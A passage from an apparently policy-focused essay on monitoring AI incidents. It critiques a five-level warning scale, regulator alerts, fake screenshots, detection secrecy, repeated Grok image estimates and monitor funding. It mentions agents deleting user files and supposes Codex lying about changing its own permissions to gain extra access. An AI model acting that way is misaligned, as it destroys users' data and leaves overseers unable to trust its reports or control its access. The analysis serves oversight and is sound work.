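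| 3: high | Consistent patterns across several deployments |
| 4: severe | Widespread incidents, hidden strategies or measurable harm |
| 5: emergency | Control has failed, and harm is spreading on a large scale |

The institute deliberately doesn't say which level applies today. The scale would be hard to use in its current form. The Observatory's many reports of agents deleting files suggest at least Level 3, and the lost data could count as the "measurable harm" of Level 4. Yet most of these incidents were small enough for one user to handle.

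Another criterion for Level 4 is that a single case shows three or more of the institute's seven indicators. The indicators overlap, so an incident involving one small file could easily meet this criterion and justify a "severe" warning. If Codex had lied about changing its permissions, for example, the lie would count as deception, the secret pursuit of an unwanted goal as scheming, and the extra permissions as unauthorized resource acquisition.

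The levels also use incident counts, not rates, so wider use of agents could raise the warning level even if each agent became safer. A better scale would rate the worst confirmed harm separately from how common the behavior is, and specify what evidence would lower the level.

Mandatory reporting should come first among the three proposals. An international monitor would be much more useful if it could compare public posts with company reports, and a warning level based only on posts would partly measure how much people complain.

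### Objections to sending regulators more alerts

If CLTR had forwarded every incident it counted in July 2026, officials would have received about ten a day and soon stopped reading them, including the important ones. Researchers can avoid this by sending individual alerts only for severe or unusually well-documented cases and putting the rest in a monthly summary. They should also record what happens to each alert. If 50 alerts in a row lead to no useful reply or action, the threshold for sending them is probably too low.

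A company could pay people to post fake screenshots of a rival's agent, or pranksters could post them on their own. Thirty such posts would look like a pattern in the agent's behavior. Regulators therefore have good reason never to restrict a service on the basis of posts alone, and to ask the developer for records that the posters couldn't have altered.

Keeping detection methods secret would make them harder to fool, but also harder for outsiders to check. Bollinger and colleagues suggest publishing the general framework and sharing the most specific detection signatures only with trusted investigators. That is reasonable for signatures such as the names agents use on wikis, but the rules for counting incidents should remain public so that outsiders can judge the totals.

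Estimates tend to lose their qualifications as people repeat them. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH estimated that Grok made three million sexualized images but warned that it had not examined the original photos or determined whether people had consented. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless describes all three million as non-consensual. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of a range. CCDH also counted sexualized images, which may not match the legal definition of child sexual abuse images.

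This gives X an easy way to attack the evidence, though it doesn't make the Grok scandal less serious. Every published count should come with a range and one sentence about what it doesn't show, both next to the number so that journalists and officials copy them too. Withholding the counts would be worse, because politicians would then rely on the most shocking screenshot.

A monitor paid by AI companies may hesitate to criticize them. One paid by a government may ignore that government's own AI systems or exaggerate a foreign rival's failures. Bollinger and colleagues prefer mostly philanthropic money, but admit that foundations can change their priorities and are not accountable to voters. They recommend donors from several regions, limits on how much each can give, and some government money through international bodies. They would count money that a company gives through a foundation as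 company money.

These rules reduce the risk of bias, though $50 million will be harder to raise if the largest donors can give only a small share. Findings are also more credible if different groups can repeat the work. CCDH and the New York Times have different sources of income and used different methods, and both found more than a million sexualized images. A regulator can trust that agreement more than either organization's assurance that its funders have no influence.
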